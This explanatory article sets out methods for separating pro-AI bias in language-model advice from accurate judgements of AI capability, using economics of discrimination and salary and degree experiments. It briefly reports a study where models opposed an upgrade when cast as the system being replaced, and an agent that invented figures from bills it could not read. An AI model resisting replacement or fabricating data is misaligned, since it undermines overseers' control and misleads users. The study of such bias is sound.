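# Telling pro-AI bias apart from accurate assessment of AI capability

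## What a lean toward AI shows and what it leaves open

Pro-AI bias is a tendency of AI systems to favour AI more than the facts support, in advice or in estimates. The question comes up mostly with language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. People ask them what to study, where to invest, and whether to give a job to a person or a machine. A recommendation of AI may be good advice, since AI is the better option for many tasks, but it looks suspicious when it comes from a model that is itself AI.

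Counting how often models recommend AI does not show whether they are biased toward it or assessing it accurately. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) found AI in about three quarters of the top-five lists that eleven models wrote. They called this prominence rather than bias because no reference list establishes how often AI should appear.

A hypothetical insurer handles 100 types of claim and must choose AI or human handling for each. It asks a language model, which recommends AI for 78 of them. This lean toward AI is accurate if AI would in fact do better on 78 types, but it oversells AI if AI would do better on only 60. The model recommends AI for 78 types in both cases, so that number alone doesn't show whether the model is biased.

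### The basic terms

The *adviser* is the AI system whose recommendation or estimate about AI is under review. Its *lean* is how often, or how strongly, it favours AI options, regardless of whether it is right to. At the insurer, the lean is 78 in 100. A *benchmark* is the outcome, measurement or comparison group against which a reviewer judges the lean. The best benchmark is *ground truth*, a record of which option was better, obtained independently of the adviser. The insurer would have this record if it ran both kinds of handling side by side for a year and counted the mistakes.

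*Pro-AI bias*, in the strict sense, is the part of a lean toward AI that exceeds what the benchmark supports, whatever its cause. One possible cause is *self-interest*, which here means that the advice changes because the adviser or systems like it stand to gain. The term doesn't imply that the adviser has feelings or plans.

When the advice is a number, the useful measure is *signed error*, the estimate minus the actual value. Suppose the adviser estimates that AI would settle 92% of windscreen claims correctly and human staff 85%, but the true figures are 87% and 88%. The signed errors are +5 points for AI and −3 points for staff. Both errors favour AI, and together they lead the adviser to rank AI above staff, even though staff are more accurate. The sizes of the errors alone would show only that the adviser was slightly inaccurate about both.

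### Rival explanations

An adviser may lean toward AI because the AI option is better, and this explanation deserves serious consideration. The adviser may even have grounds that the published record lacks. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) raises the possibility that recent models' estimates about AI rest partly on what these systems can do, and not only on what people have written about them. The evidence for such self-knowledge is patchy, as the paper acknowledges. Still, an adviser isn't wrong just because it rates AI more highly than most commentators do.

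Another possible explanation is that models hold mistaken beliefs, where a "belief" is the factual estimate that a model's answers imply. Publicity may be one source of these beliefs. AI attracts a great deal of enthusiastic writing, and Trabelsi and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that models learn to treat this enthusiasm as a sign of value. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) give some support to this mechanism in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*. They used OLMo, a family of models whose training text is fully public, and counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appeared in that text. They then asked the models which of two was more popular. The larger model's ranking had a correlation of 0.795 with the counts, where 1 would be a perfect match. Wikipedia page views, an outside measure of popularity,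 had a correlation of 0.755 with the counts. Among rarely mentioned names, the figures were 0.308 and 0.101. The overall difference is small, and the study concerns fame rather than merit, so it makes the publicity explanation plausible for AI but doesn't establish it.

Outdated facts are the other source. A model's knowledge stops at a training cutoff, and *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes a model that gave guidance based on superseded, less protective thresholds with no sign of doubt. An adviser with old information about a fast-improving technology will often understate its capability. Mistaken beliefs about AI can therefore be too favorable or too unfavorable, and studies have found both. The models in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) all overestimated their success on coding tasks, while the agents in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) mostly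 overestimated how long they would take to do their work.

Poor judgement can also produce a lean, with no tilt toward AI at all. Suppose AI handling is better for a share *p* of claim types, and the adviser picks the wrong option with probability *e*, equally often in both directions. On average it then recommends AI for a share

*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *p* + *e*(1 − 2*p*).

The last term is the excess. With *p* at 40% and *e* at 25%, even-handed error alone makes the adviser recommend AI for 45% of types, five points too many. Where AI is usually better, the same kind of error makes the adviser recommend it too rarely. With *p* at 90% and *e* at 15%, it recommends AI for 78% of types. If the adviser is wrong no more than half the time, the share of types for which it recommends AI is always between the true share and one half. So, luck aside, even-handed error could explain the insurer's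 78 only if AI were better for more than 78 types.

Finally, a model's advice may depend on its own stake in the outcome. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models identical facts about a software upgrade. They report that most of the models often opposed the upgrade when cast as the system facing replacement and backed it when cast as the successor. But a preference for AI can have other sources. Trabelsi and colleagues also mention training on human ratings, which rewards answers that sound helpful or ambitious, and "use AI" may be one of those answers.

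### One figure, many splits

The relation between these quantities is an identity:

observed lean = lean the facts justify + excess.

It holds by definition, because the excess is whatever remains after subtracting the justified part. For the same reason, it provides no information by itself. Until someone measures the justified part, only the total is known, and the excess may have several causes. Each row below shows one possible breakdown of the insurer's 78 recommendations.

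| Types where AI is in fact better | Added by mistaken beliefs | Added by random error | Added by the adviser's stake | AI recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 78 |
| 60 | +18 | 0 | 0 | 78 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | +18 | 78 |
| 90 | 0 | −12 | 0 | 78 |
| 78 | −10 | 0 | +10 | 78 |

Real causes would interact rather than add up so neatly, which would make even more splits possible. In the bottom row, outdated facts lower the number of recommendations for AI by ten and the stake raises it by ten, so the total is exactly right. A reviewer who compared only totals with outcomes would pass this adviser, although it may well have chosen AI for the wrong types of claim.

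In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rank competing AI products, then compared the rankings with the products' scores on performance tests. The models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the scores justified. The audit compared AI products with each other, not with people, but the same reasoning applies to both comparisons. A high rank is evidence of bias only if performance doesn't fully account for it.

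### The same problem in the economics of discrimination

Economists faced this difficulty long before language models existed, when they tried to explain why an employer offers one group lower wages than another. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) describes two classical accounts. In taste-based discrimination, the employer values two equally productive people differently because of who they are. In statistical discrimination, the employer cares only about productivity but cannot fully observe it, and so uses group membership as a clue. Economists traditionally assumed that the employer's beliefs about the groups were accurate. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption, so an employer with no distaste for either group may still offer one lower wages because of mistaken beliefs about its productivity.

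In their model an evaluator sees a worker's group and a noisy signal of productivity *s*, such as a test score. The evaluator holds a belief about the group's average productivity (*μ*), about how tightly its members cluster around that average (*τ*), and about how precise the signal is (*η*). The evaluator hires when the resulting estimate of the worker's productivity reaches a threshold *u*, which works out as

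*s* ≥ ((*τ* + *η*)/*η*) × *u* − (*τ*/*η*) × *μ*.

Distaste for a group raises the threshold *u*, and a low opinion of its productivity lowers the believed average *μ*. Either change raises the score that its members need. Bohren and colleagues illustrate this with *τ* = 0.5 and *η* = 2, which make the required score 1.25*u* − 0.25*μ*. For group M, the threshold is 6 and the believed average is 5, so the required score is 6.25. Three different evaluators could all require 6.75 from group F, and their hiring records would be identical. The first thinks the groups are equally productive but sets F a threshold of 6.4. The second sets both groups a threshold of 6 but thinks F averages only 3. The third sets F a threshold of 6.3 and thinks F averages 4.5.

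Bohren and colleagues prove that outcome data can sometimes reject accurate statistical discrimination but cannot separate preference from inaccurate belief. Suppose the researcher learns that F truly averages 4.5 and M truly averages 5. An evaluator with correct beliefs and no distaste would then demand 6.375 from F, so the observed 6.75 rules that evaluator out. In the terms of the identity, the true averages justify a gap of 0.125 between the groups, the observed gap is 0.5, and the excess is 0.375. Either distaste or a false belief could account for that excess.

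Their experiment shows that a reasonable reading of outcomes can be badly wrong. They recruited 589 people as "workers" to answer 50 maths questions, and 577 others as "employers" to make wage offers based on short profiles. The employers offered Americans 2.14 cents less than Indians, although the Americans had answered slightly more questions correctly (0.65 more, a difference within the range of chance). A researcher who assumed the employers' beliefs were accurate would conclude that they were prejudiced against Americans. But the employers had also said they expected the Americans to answer 2.72 fewer questions correctly. Since each correct answer earned the employer one cent, this mistaken belief more than accounts for the wage gap, and the remaining difference slightly favours the Americans. When the employers saw the true averages and made new offers, the Indian workers' wage advantage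 fell by about half.

The version that the *Review of Economics and Statistics* published in 2025 names three kinds of extra data that can locate the source, and Bohren and colleagues are careful about what each can deliver:

- Asking evaluators for their beliefs separates belief from preference. Only a comparison with true outcomes reveals whether the beliefs are accurate.
- Varying how much evidence of the same sort evaluators see, for instance one customer review or five, isolates preference, but leaves open which belief is at work.
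- Giving evaluators the correct figures should move those who were merely misinformed. If dislike is driving the belief, the choices are unlikely to budge.

All three carry over to an AI adviser. The insurer can ask for the adviser's accuracy estimates as well as its recommendation, supply a longer sample of past claims, or state the measured 87% and 88% and ask again. If the adviser then switched to recommending human handling of windscreen claims, that would suggest bad figures had caused its earlier recommendation. If it didn't switch, the cause would be less clear, since the adviser might prefer AI or might use the information poorly. The model doesn't include random error of that sort, so a reviewer of AI advice has to test for it separately. "Taste" corresponds to any preference for AI, not only self-interest.

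### An excess is not a motive

Whether an adviser favours AI too much and why it does so are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the other. The first requires a benchmark, which Dubash and Friedler used to measure an excess of 0.2 positions. But a model might rank products the same way, without regard to who gains, if it had read more about its own maker's products or knew only last year's scores for rival ones.

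Testing for a motive requires varying the adviser's stake while keeping the facts fixed. The role reversals that Migliarini and colleagues counted are evidence of this kind. Counting them did not require judging whether the upgrade was worth making, so the counts do not show how far the advice was from the right answer. The adviser in the bottom row of the table, for example, would fail a test of its stake but show no excess.

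Economists studying discrimination have often failed to separate biased preferences from mistaken beliefs. Of 105 empirical papers that Bohren and colleagues reviewed, 49 tested taste-based against statistical discrimination and only 7 tested for inaccurate beliefs. Reviewers of AI advice could easily make the same mistake, because self-interest is a more appealing explanation than an outdated statistic. If the advice leans too far toward AI, the insurer has enough reason to discount it, whatever the cause. The cause matters when the insurer wants to correct the lean, because current figures may fix a mistaken belief but would do little about self-interest.

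### The order of the tests

1. Turn the recommendation into a claim specific enough to be wrong, such as "AI will settle more windscreen claims correctly than the present staff".
2. Compare it with what happened. Depending on the advice, this means setting estimates against recorded values, predictions about AI's abilities against its performance, or choices against the option that proved better.
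3. If there is an excess, find out whether the adviser picks equally inferior options that have nothing to do with AI just as often. If it does, poor judgement is the likelier explanation.
4. Hide which option is AI, then change what the adviser stands to gain, keeping everything else the same.
5. Put the same cases to human experts, whose own errors also need checking.
6. Where outcomes are missing, fall back on substitutes such as the majority verdict of other models, and claim correspondingly less.

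## Turning a recommendation into a claim that can be checked

The advice "use AI" can't be proved wrong, because it doesn't specify the task, the alternative or how to judge which is better. The reviewer should therefore start by rewriting it as a claim that could prove false, before seeing any results, because a vague claim is easy to reinterpret to fit them.

Another invented insurer, larger than the one above, sorts its claims into 200 types, such as cracked windscreens, burst pipes and stolen bicycles. It asks an adviser whether to route each type to AI or to its staff. The adviser recommends AI for 160 types and staff for 40, so its lean is 80%. The insurer has to settle six things before it can check this advice.

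| Part of the claim | The insurer's version | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The AI system installed on 1 January 2027, working alone, or the present staff, working without it | The advice survives any failure, because some other system might have done better |
| Task | Deciding whether to pay a claim, and how much, for one type of claim | Good results on windscreens pass as support for using AI on burst pipes |
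| Aim | Fewer wrong settlements (the insurer can afford either option) | Nobody can say which measure matters |
| Measure | Wrong settlements per 100 claims, counted by auditors who don't know who settled each claim | One side cites speed and the other cites errors |
| Date | Advice given on 1 January 2027 | Later versions of the system earn credit for the advice, or earlier ones count against it |
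| Time horizon | Claims that arrive in the following 12 months | Either side can stop counting when the figures suit it |

For burst pipes, where the adviser recommended AI, the full claim is:

> For burst-pipe claims that arrive in 2027, the AI system will wrongly settle fewer per 100 than the present staff.

The insurer assigns each incoming claim to AI or staff at random, so that neither gets the easier ones. A tie counts in favor of staff, because switching to AI would bring no gain. Rare types of claim need a longer test period. If staff err on 6% of claims and AI on 10%, then with 20 claims each, staff will make about one error and AI about two, and chance could easily reverse that difference.

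The advice now consists of 200 claims, 160 that AI will make fewer errors and 40 that it won't. The 40 matter too, because the adviser undersells AI if it wrongly keeps staff on those types. A summary claim such as "AI is better for most types" would be too easy to satisfy. It would be true if AI were better for only 101 of the 200 types, but at least 59 of the 160 recommendations of AI would then be wrong.

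### How the measure can reverse the answer

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared human freelancers with four AI agents, programs that carry out work on a computer by themselves, on the same 16 tasks, ranging from data analysis to logo design. On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the two agents with cost estimates cost $0.94 and $2.39. But the agents' success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower than the humans', and one agent that could not read scanned bills made up plausible numbers instead. The agents date from 2025, so the size of the gap is out of date. The study is still a useful example because "AI is better at this work" was true for speed and cost but not for correctness.

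An aim can also combine several measures, and then the answer depends on how much each one counts. Suppose AI costs *c*<sub>A</sub> per claim and gets a share *e*<sub>A</sub> wrong, staff cost *c*<sub>S</sub> and get *e*<sub>S</sub> wrong, and each error costs the insurer *L*. AI is the cheaper choice overall when

*c*<sub>A</sub> + *e*<sub>A</sub>*L* < *c*<sub>S</sub> + *e*<sub>S</sub>*L*.

If AI costs less per claim but errs more often, it has the lower total cost only when *L*, the cost of an error, is below (*c*<sub>S</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>)/(*e*<sub>A</sub> − *e*<sub>S</sub>). Suppose AI costs £4 per claim and errs on 10%, while staff cost £30 and err on 6%. The threshold is then £26/0.04, or £650. If an error on a stolen bicycle costs £200, the total cost per claim is £24 with AI and £42 with staff. If an error on a burst pipe costs £2,000, the total is £204 with AI and £150 with staff.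 An adviser that recommended AI for both types could be exactly right about AI's accuracy and still be wrong about burst pipes, because it had misjudged what errors cost this insurer. The measure in the table counts only errors, so it would favour staff for both types.

Scores on standard tests cause a similar problem when an adviser uses them to support a recommendation for a particular job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on regular tasks at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They judged the work, which included graphic design and planning research projects, by the standards they expect of humans. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A follow-up by Hong (2026), *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, covered six models, including the top two on Epoch's own capabilities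 index, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why test scores can overstate a model's usefulness. Test designers often set the difficulty relative to earlier AI rather than to people, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models for the tests. So a model could be the strongest available, as an adviser claims, and still be unable to do a given job. The claim also needs a pass mark that suits the aim. A score of 65% might be high enough for a first draft that an employee will revise, but far too low for replacing the employee.

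### Why the claim needs a date and named tools

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice tested whether AI speeds up experienced open-source programmers (METR, 2026). The programmers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In a second study, which began that August, ten programmers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI (38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

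METR considers the later figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. It still thinks programmers were likely gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year before. "AI slows experienced programmers down" is therefore a reasonable reading of the evidence on early-2025 tools but a poor guide to later ones. An adviser that repeated it without a date could understate AI's usefulness even while citing a real experiment.

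Time was also hard to measure in the second study, because some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent ran and found it hard to report how long a task had taken. In such cases, the time spent working can differ widely from the time until the job is finished, so a claim that AI "saves time" has to specify which one.

### What an open-ended question can show

The questions in the open-ended experiment by Trabelsi and colleagues lacked most of these parts. The researchers put 100 questions to 11 models, 25 each on investment, study, careers and startups. Every question asked for five items, and none described a user or gave an aim, a measure or a time horizon. A typical one was "What are the five best job roles currently?", where "best" could mean the best paid, the most secure or the easiest to enter.

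The researchers counted a list as including AI if any item contained a term such as "machine learning", "prompt engineering" or "AI" itself. By that rule AI appeared in 827 of the 1,100 lists, or 75.18%. Its mean rank when present was 1.230, which is possible only if it came first in at least three quarters of those lists. The results varied a great deal by domain:

| Domain | Lists that include AI | Mean rank when present |
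|---|---|---|
| Startups | 99.27% | 1.020 |
| Study | 98.55% | 1.074 |
| Careers | 61.45% | 1.735 |
| Investment | 41.45% | 1.317 |

Part of this variation probably comes from the questions. Several of the startup questions ask for software ideas, where a product with AI in it is an obvious answer, and the counting rule treats an "AI bookkeeping tool" the same as the whole field of AI. Ten of the 25 investment questions ask for asset classes or portfolio strategies, where the usual answers are things like bonds or index funds. If the models never named AI for those ten, they named it in 69% of the other investment lists. The overall rate of 75.18% therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as on the models.

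The first version of the paper, from January 2026, tested 17 models and treated such results as evidence of bias. Trabelsi and colleagues argued that proprietary models' almost deterministic recommendations of AI in several domains implied a rigid default rather than an assessment of the options. The October revision, which reports the 11 models above, drops that inference and describes AI only as prominent, because nobody knows how often it should appear.

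The revision is right, because if AI is among the five best fields to study, an accurate adviser will recommend it whenever someone asks. The 25 questions in each domain cover five subjects, each phrased five ways, so some consistency is desirable. The list also stops at five. An accurate adviser would always include AI if it were narrowly the fifth-best option and never if it were narrowly the sixth, so even a rate of 100% is weak evidence of how highly the adviser rates AI.

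The same gap affects comparisons between models. On identical questions, Granite-4.1-30B included AI in 57% of its lists and Gemma-4-31B in 86%. Granite may recommend AI too rarely, Gemma may recommend it too often, or the two may have interpreted "best" differently.

A rigid default would still be a fault, so the concern in the first version was justified. To detect one, a reviewer needs questions where AI is the right answer for some people and the wrong answer for others. The reviewer could ask for career advice for a school-leaver who enjoys programming, and then for a nurse two years from retirement. If the adviser put AI first for both, that would be much stronger evidence of a default than any number of lists written without a particular person in mind.

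The paper's first version compared the models' investment advice with expert opinion. The proprietary models recommended AI in 70% of cases, at an average position of 1.54, while the experts it cited were more cautious and some called AI a bubble. But a sector can currently be among the five leading ones and also be overpriced. The models may have been answering a question about recent growth, while the experts were warning about future losses. Without a stated aim and time horizon, the two views do not contradict each other. The paper's salary and degree estimates don't have this problem, because they can be checked against official records.

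The wording of the questions might also steer models toward whatever is new and popular, because all 100 pair a word such as "best" or "leading" with a time expression such as "currently". The experiment did not include versions without these words, so it cannot show whether the wording raises the rate.

The five phrasings also gave different results from one another. Leaving out any one of them produces an overall rate between 72.05% and 76.70%, which looks steady. But each phrasing accounts for only a fifth of the lists, so removing it hardly moves the average. Working backwards, the phrasing whose removal lowers the rate to 72.05% must itself have had a rate of

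5 × 75.18 − 4 × 72.05 ≈ 88%.

The same calculation gives 69% for the phrasing at the other end. A 19-point difference between near-synonyms is large, though some of it may be legitimate, because "most promising" refers to the future and "leading" to the present.

A reviewer could test advice about what to study by asking the adviser a narrower question, such as which of five named degrees, begun at a particular university in autumn 2027, will lead to the highest median pay five years after graduation. The reviewer could later check the answer against pay records. To get a result sooner, the reviewer could ask about students who graduated at least five years ago, as long as the adviser has not seen their pay figures.

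## Comparing estimates with recorded outcomes

If a claim concerns a measurable quantity, the reviewer can compare the adviser's figure with the recorded one. The reviewer needs the adviser's numerical estimates for AI cases and for similar cases without AI. The reviewer computes the signed error of each estimate, then subtracts one group's average error from the other's.

Suppose the insurer with 200 types of claim asks its adviser to estimate how often AI and staff will each wrongly settle storm-damage claims, then measures both rates. All the figures are invented.

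| | Adviser's estimate | Measured rate | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4% | 6% | −2 points |
| Staff | 7% | 6.5% | +0.5 points |
| AI's advantage | 3 points | 0.5 points | 2.5 points too large |

A low error rate is good, so the −2 flatters AI and the +0.5 makes staff look worse than they are. The two errors are 2.5 points apart, which is also the difference between the claimed advantage of 3 points and the real one of 0.5. These always agree. If *a* and *h* are the actual error rates of AI and humans, and *â* and *ĥ* are the estimates, then

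(*ĥ* − *h*) − (*â* − *a*) = (*ĥ* − *â*) − (*h* − *a*).

The right-hand side is the claimed advantage minus the real one, so a real advantage doesn't count as bias as long as the records capture it.

The adviser was right that AI makes fewer errors, but exaggerating the advantage could still lead to a bad decision. If switching to AI is worth the expense only when it prevents at least one error per 100 claims, someone who trusts the adviser's estimate of 3 percentage points would switch even though the actual advantage of 0.5 points is too small to justify it.

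Chance also affects the measured rates. If the insurer audited 2,000 claims handled by AI and 2,000 handled by staff, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.5 points either way. AI's real advantage could then be anywhere from −1 to 2 points, and the excess anywhere from 1 to 4. The insurer could be fairly confident that the adviser had exaggerated, but wouldn't know whether AI was better than staff. A single exaggeration may be a mistake rather than bias, so the insurer should average the excess over many types of claim.

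### Why the test needs similar non-AI cases

Without the figures for staff, the insurer would know only that the adviser had understated AI's error rate by 2 points, which could reflect too much optimism about both staff and AI. If the adviser had estimated 4.5% for staff, both signed errors would be −2 and the excess would be zero.

The non-AI cases must also resemble the AI cases. The insurer ensures this by assigning claims at random, but most records don't come from experiments. Suppose an adviser overestimates the pay of all senior jobs, and AI jobs are more often senior. It will then overestimate pay for AI jobs by more on average, even if its estimates don't depend on whether a job involves AI. A matched comparison removes this difference by comparing senior AI jobs with other senior jobs. But it can only match on what the records contain, so any difference they omit may still affect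 the result.

### The salary experiment

Trabelsi and colleagues applied this test to salaries, using applications US employers file to hire foreign workers on H-1B visas, which cover jobs requiring specialised knowledge. One of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, scored each job title from 0 to 100 for how clearly it indicated AI work. The researchers counted scores of 70 or more as AI jobs and scores of 30 or less as other jobs, and dropped the rest. A human expert judged 200 of the titles without seeing the labels, and agreed with the labels on 190.

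The researchers then matched full-time AI jobs with other full-time jobs that had the same fiscal year, occupation code, state, industry and official wage level. This produced 2,004 records, half of them AI jobs, in 655 matched groups. Most groups (495) contained just one AI job and one other job. Eleven models estimated the yearly salary for every record. They were given the job title, occupation, city, state, industry and number of positions, but not the employer, the wage level or any recorded wage.

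For model *m* and job *i*, the signed error as a percentage is

*e*<sub>im</sub> = 100 × (*ŵ*<sub>im</sub> − *w*<sub>i</sub>) / *w*<sub>i</sub>,

where *ŵ* is the estimate and *w* the recorded wage. The average error was +11.03% for AI jobs and +3.51% for the others. If the study had covered only AI jobs, all 11 points might have looked like enthusiasm for AI, but about a third of that overestimate appears for other jobs too.

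The researchers calculated the adjusted gap with a regression:

*e*<sub>im</sub> = *β* × AI<sub>i</sub> + (a constant for the job's matched group) + (a constant for the model) + remaining error.

AI<sub>i</sub> is 1 for an AI job and 0 for any other, so *β* is the average difference between AI jobs and other jobs in the same group. It came to 7.52 percentage points. This is almost identical to the simple difference between the two averages, because every group contains equal numbers of AI jobs and other jobs. The gap hardly changed when the researchers varied the analysis:

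| Analysis | Gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 7.52 points | 6.24 to 8.81 |
| Every matched group counts equally | 8.51 points | 6.98 to 10.04 |
| One pair from each group | 8.55 points | 6.94 to 10.16 |
| Without the model that labelled the titles | 7.71 points | 6.42 to 9.01 |
| Ratio of estimate to wage, on a log scale | 7.09% | 5.93 to 8.27 |

The last row deals with the asymmetry of percentage errors. An estimate can be more than 100% too high but never more than 100% too low, so a few very large overestimates can distort an average, and using logarithms reduces their influence.

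All eleven models showed a gap, from 4.6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek is an outlier, and the other ten average 6.4. The paper's first version, which tested different models and did not match on wage level, found a larger gap in proprietary models (10.29 points) than in open-weight ones (4.24), whose files anyone can download. The revision no longer shows that contrast, with averages of about 7.0 for proprietary models and 7.8 for open-weight ones.

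Matching by state can pair a job in San Francisco with one in Fresno. If the models overestimate wages in expensive cities and AI jobs cluster there, some of the gap comes from location. The job titles may also differ in more than their reference to AI. A "lead machine learning engineer" sounds more senior than a "software developer", and the models may estimate a higher wage because of the word "lead".

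### What the wage records measure

A more serious question is whether AI jobs really pay more than the matched jobs. Trabelsi and colleagues reply that their analysis accounts for real differences because it compares each estimate with a recorded outcome and with matched non-AI cases. The algebra above supports them only if the recorded wage includes any extra pay for AI jobs. According to their appendix, the recorded wage is the "prevailing wage", which is not what the worker earns.

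The prevailing wage is a legal minimum meant to stop employers from using foreign workers to undercut local pay. An employer must pay an H-1B worker at least this amount, or what it pays its similar employees if that is more. The US Department of Labor's *Improving Wage Protections for the Temporary and Permanent Employment* (2026), which proposes raising these minimums, explains how the department sets them. The department uses a government survey of wages by occupation and area, but the survey does not record workers' skills, experience or responsibilities within an occupation. The department therefore calculates four wage levels from the spread of wages, at roughly the 17th, 34th, 50th and 67th percentiles.

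A job's title can influence its occupation code and wage level, but once those and the area are set, the survey figure is the same for every title. For example, a "machine learning engineer" and a "payments engineer" who are both classified as software developers, at the same level and in the same city, have the same prevailing wage, even if one earns $50,000 more.

An employer may instead rely on a union agreement or a private pay survey, which might distinguish AI jobs. But the Department of Labor's *LCA Record Layout FY2023 Q2*, which lists the contents of the files, describes the wage level as belonging to the government survey. Trabelsi and colleagues kept only records with a wage level, so most of their prevailing wages probably come from that survey.

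They also matched jobs on occupation code, state and wage level, which largely determine the prevailing wage. Within a matched group, the prevailing wage can therefore differ because of the city, the date or an unusual wage source, but is unlikely to differ because one job involves AI. When the researchers changed only the job title, estimates rose by 10.17%, which they calculate is 7.32% more than the recorded premium for AI jobs justifies. This implies that recorded wages were about 2.7% higher for AI jobs.

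This benchmark can be misleading. In one example from the proposal, a data scientist in Florida has an offered salary of $119,028 and a prevailing wage of $75,691. A model that estimated the offered salary exactly would have an error of +57% when measured against the prevailing wage.

That is an extreme case, but pay is usually above the minimum. Across more than three million applications from fiscal years 2020 to 2025, the Department of Labor found that the minimum, called the prevailing wage, averaged $111,717, while pay averaged $121,908, or 9% more. The department cites the difference as evidence that the minimums are too low. If a reviewer checked salary estimates against the prevailing wage, an adviser with perfect knowledge of salaries would appear to overestimate them by about 9%.

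If pay exceeded the minimum by the same percentage for AI jobs and other jobs, comparing the two groups would remove most of this problem. If AI jobs exceed it by more, the test counts accurate knowledge of their pay as bias. With *p* for the prevailing wage and *w* now for actual pay,

*ŵ*/*p* = (*ŵ*/*w*) × (*w*/*p*).

The first factor on the right is the adviser's error, and the second is how far pay exceeds the minimum. Trabelsi and colleagues found that *ŵ*/*p* was 7.09% higher for AI jobs. How much of this is the adviser's error depends on how much more AI jobs pay than matched jobs with the same minimum:

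| Extra pay in AI jobs | Overestimate of AI jobs that remains, relative to other jobs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7.1% |
| 3% | 4.0% |
| 7.1% | 0% |
| 10% | −2.6% |

In the bottom row, the models would be underselling AI jobs.

There is some evidence of extra pay. *Pay and Beyond* (2025) estimates that by the end of 2025, US job advertisements asking for AI skills offered almost 30% more pay than others, after adjusting for industry, education, experience, state and date. A quarter of that difference would explain the whole gap. But the adjustments don't include occupation, so much of the 30% may reflect differences between occupations, which the matching removes. The advertisements also cover the whole labour market, and a job can require AI skills without having an AI job title.

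*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) adds that researchers usually infer these premiums from correlations. People with AI skills may be well paid for other reasons, so someone who learns those skills may not gain the same premium. This matters less for judging the adviser, whose task was only to estimate what a job pays.

Part of the 7.52 points is therefore probably accurate, but nobody knows how much. The checks in the earlier table can't show this, because they all use the same recorded wages. Typing errors are a smaller concern. The Department of Labor warns that the files may contain them because employers supply the information, but they are unlikely to favour AI jobs consistently.

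The problem should be easy to fix, because the same files list the wage offered to the worker in a separate column. Trabelsi and colleagues required each record to have a single offered wage rather than a range. That rule would make more sense if they had used the offered wage as the outcome, so the appendix may name the wrong column, in which case this objection no longer applies. Otherwise, they could recalculate the errors against offered wages without querying the models again. If a gap remained, it would be much better evidence of pro-AI bias.

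### The degree experiment

The second experiment has a better benchmark because the models estimated the same quantity the records contain. US colleges report how many degrees and other credentials they award in each program to the National Center for Education Statistics, a federal agency. Trabelsi and colleagues asked the same eleven models to estimate this number for individual programs in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

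They compared AI programs with programs in 15 neighbouring computing fields, such as computer science and information security. Matched programs had the same year and award level, and a similar number of awards the year before. Their institutions were in the same region, similar in size, and either both public or both private. This gave 608 program-years (one program in one year), half of them for AI. The models received a description of the program, the type of institution and the previous year's awards, but not the institution's name.

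In 209 of the 608 program-years, the program awarded nothing. A percentage error would require dividing by zero, so the researchers added one to both numbers and took the logarithm of their ratio:

*e* = ln[(1 + estimated awards) / (1 + actual awards)].

They averaged this error across the models for each program-year. They then used a regression to compare AI programs with the others in their matched group, adjusting for the previous year's awards. The AI coefficient *β* was about 0.25, and 100 × (e<sup>*β*</sup> − 1) gives the reported 28.47% "relative overestimation".

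This means that the ratio in the formula was 28% higher for AI programs than for matched ones, not that the models predicted 28% too many AI degrees. If two matched programs both made no awards and the models predicted three for the non-AI program, a 28% higher ratio would mean a prediction of 4.1 for the AI program, about one more. If both made 100 awards and the prediction for the non-AI program was exact, the prediction for the AI program would be 129. The measure is also far more sensitive to errors about small programs. Predicting three awards too many gives a ratio of 4 if the actual number is zero, but only 1.03 if it is 100. Because a third of the counts are zero, the result depends heavily on programs with few or no graduates.

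| Comparison | Program-years | Relative overestimation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programs | 608 | 28.47% | 12.80 to 46.32 |
| AI against general computing programs | 270 | 36.99% | 13.74 to 65.00 |
| AI against computer science only | 84 | 38.94% | 5.34 to 83.25 |
| Programs at the same institution | 116 | 32.56% | 0.22 to 75.34 |
| Programs with a record for the previous year | 462 | 14.57% | 0.28 to 30.89 |
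| 2022 only | 146 | 17.65% | −10.03 to 53.85 |
| 2023 only | 194 | 7.69% | −11.36 to 30.83 |
| 2024 only | 268 | 54.49% | 26.60 to 88.53 |

The result holds up well against closer comparison fields, though the intervals are wide. It is less consistent across years, since only the 2024 result is statistically significant on its own. That year also has the most data, and Trabelsi and colleagues don't interpret the difference between years as a trend.

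The models also vary widely. All eleven estimates are positive, but for five models the interval includes zero. Claude Sonnet 5 has the largest estimate, at 91.73%, followed by Mistral-Medium-3.5 at 73.54%. Without these two, the overall figure falls to 18.84%, which is still significant. The agreement among the eleven models is weaker evidence than it looks, because their errors are not independent.

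### Fast growth or new programs

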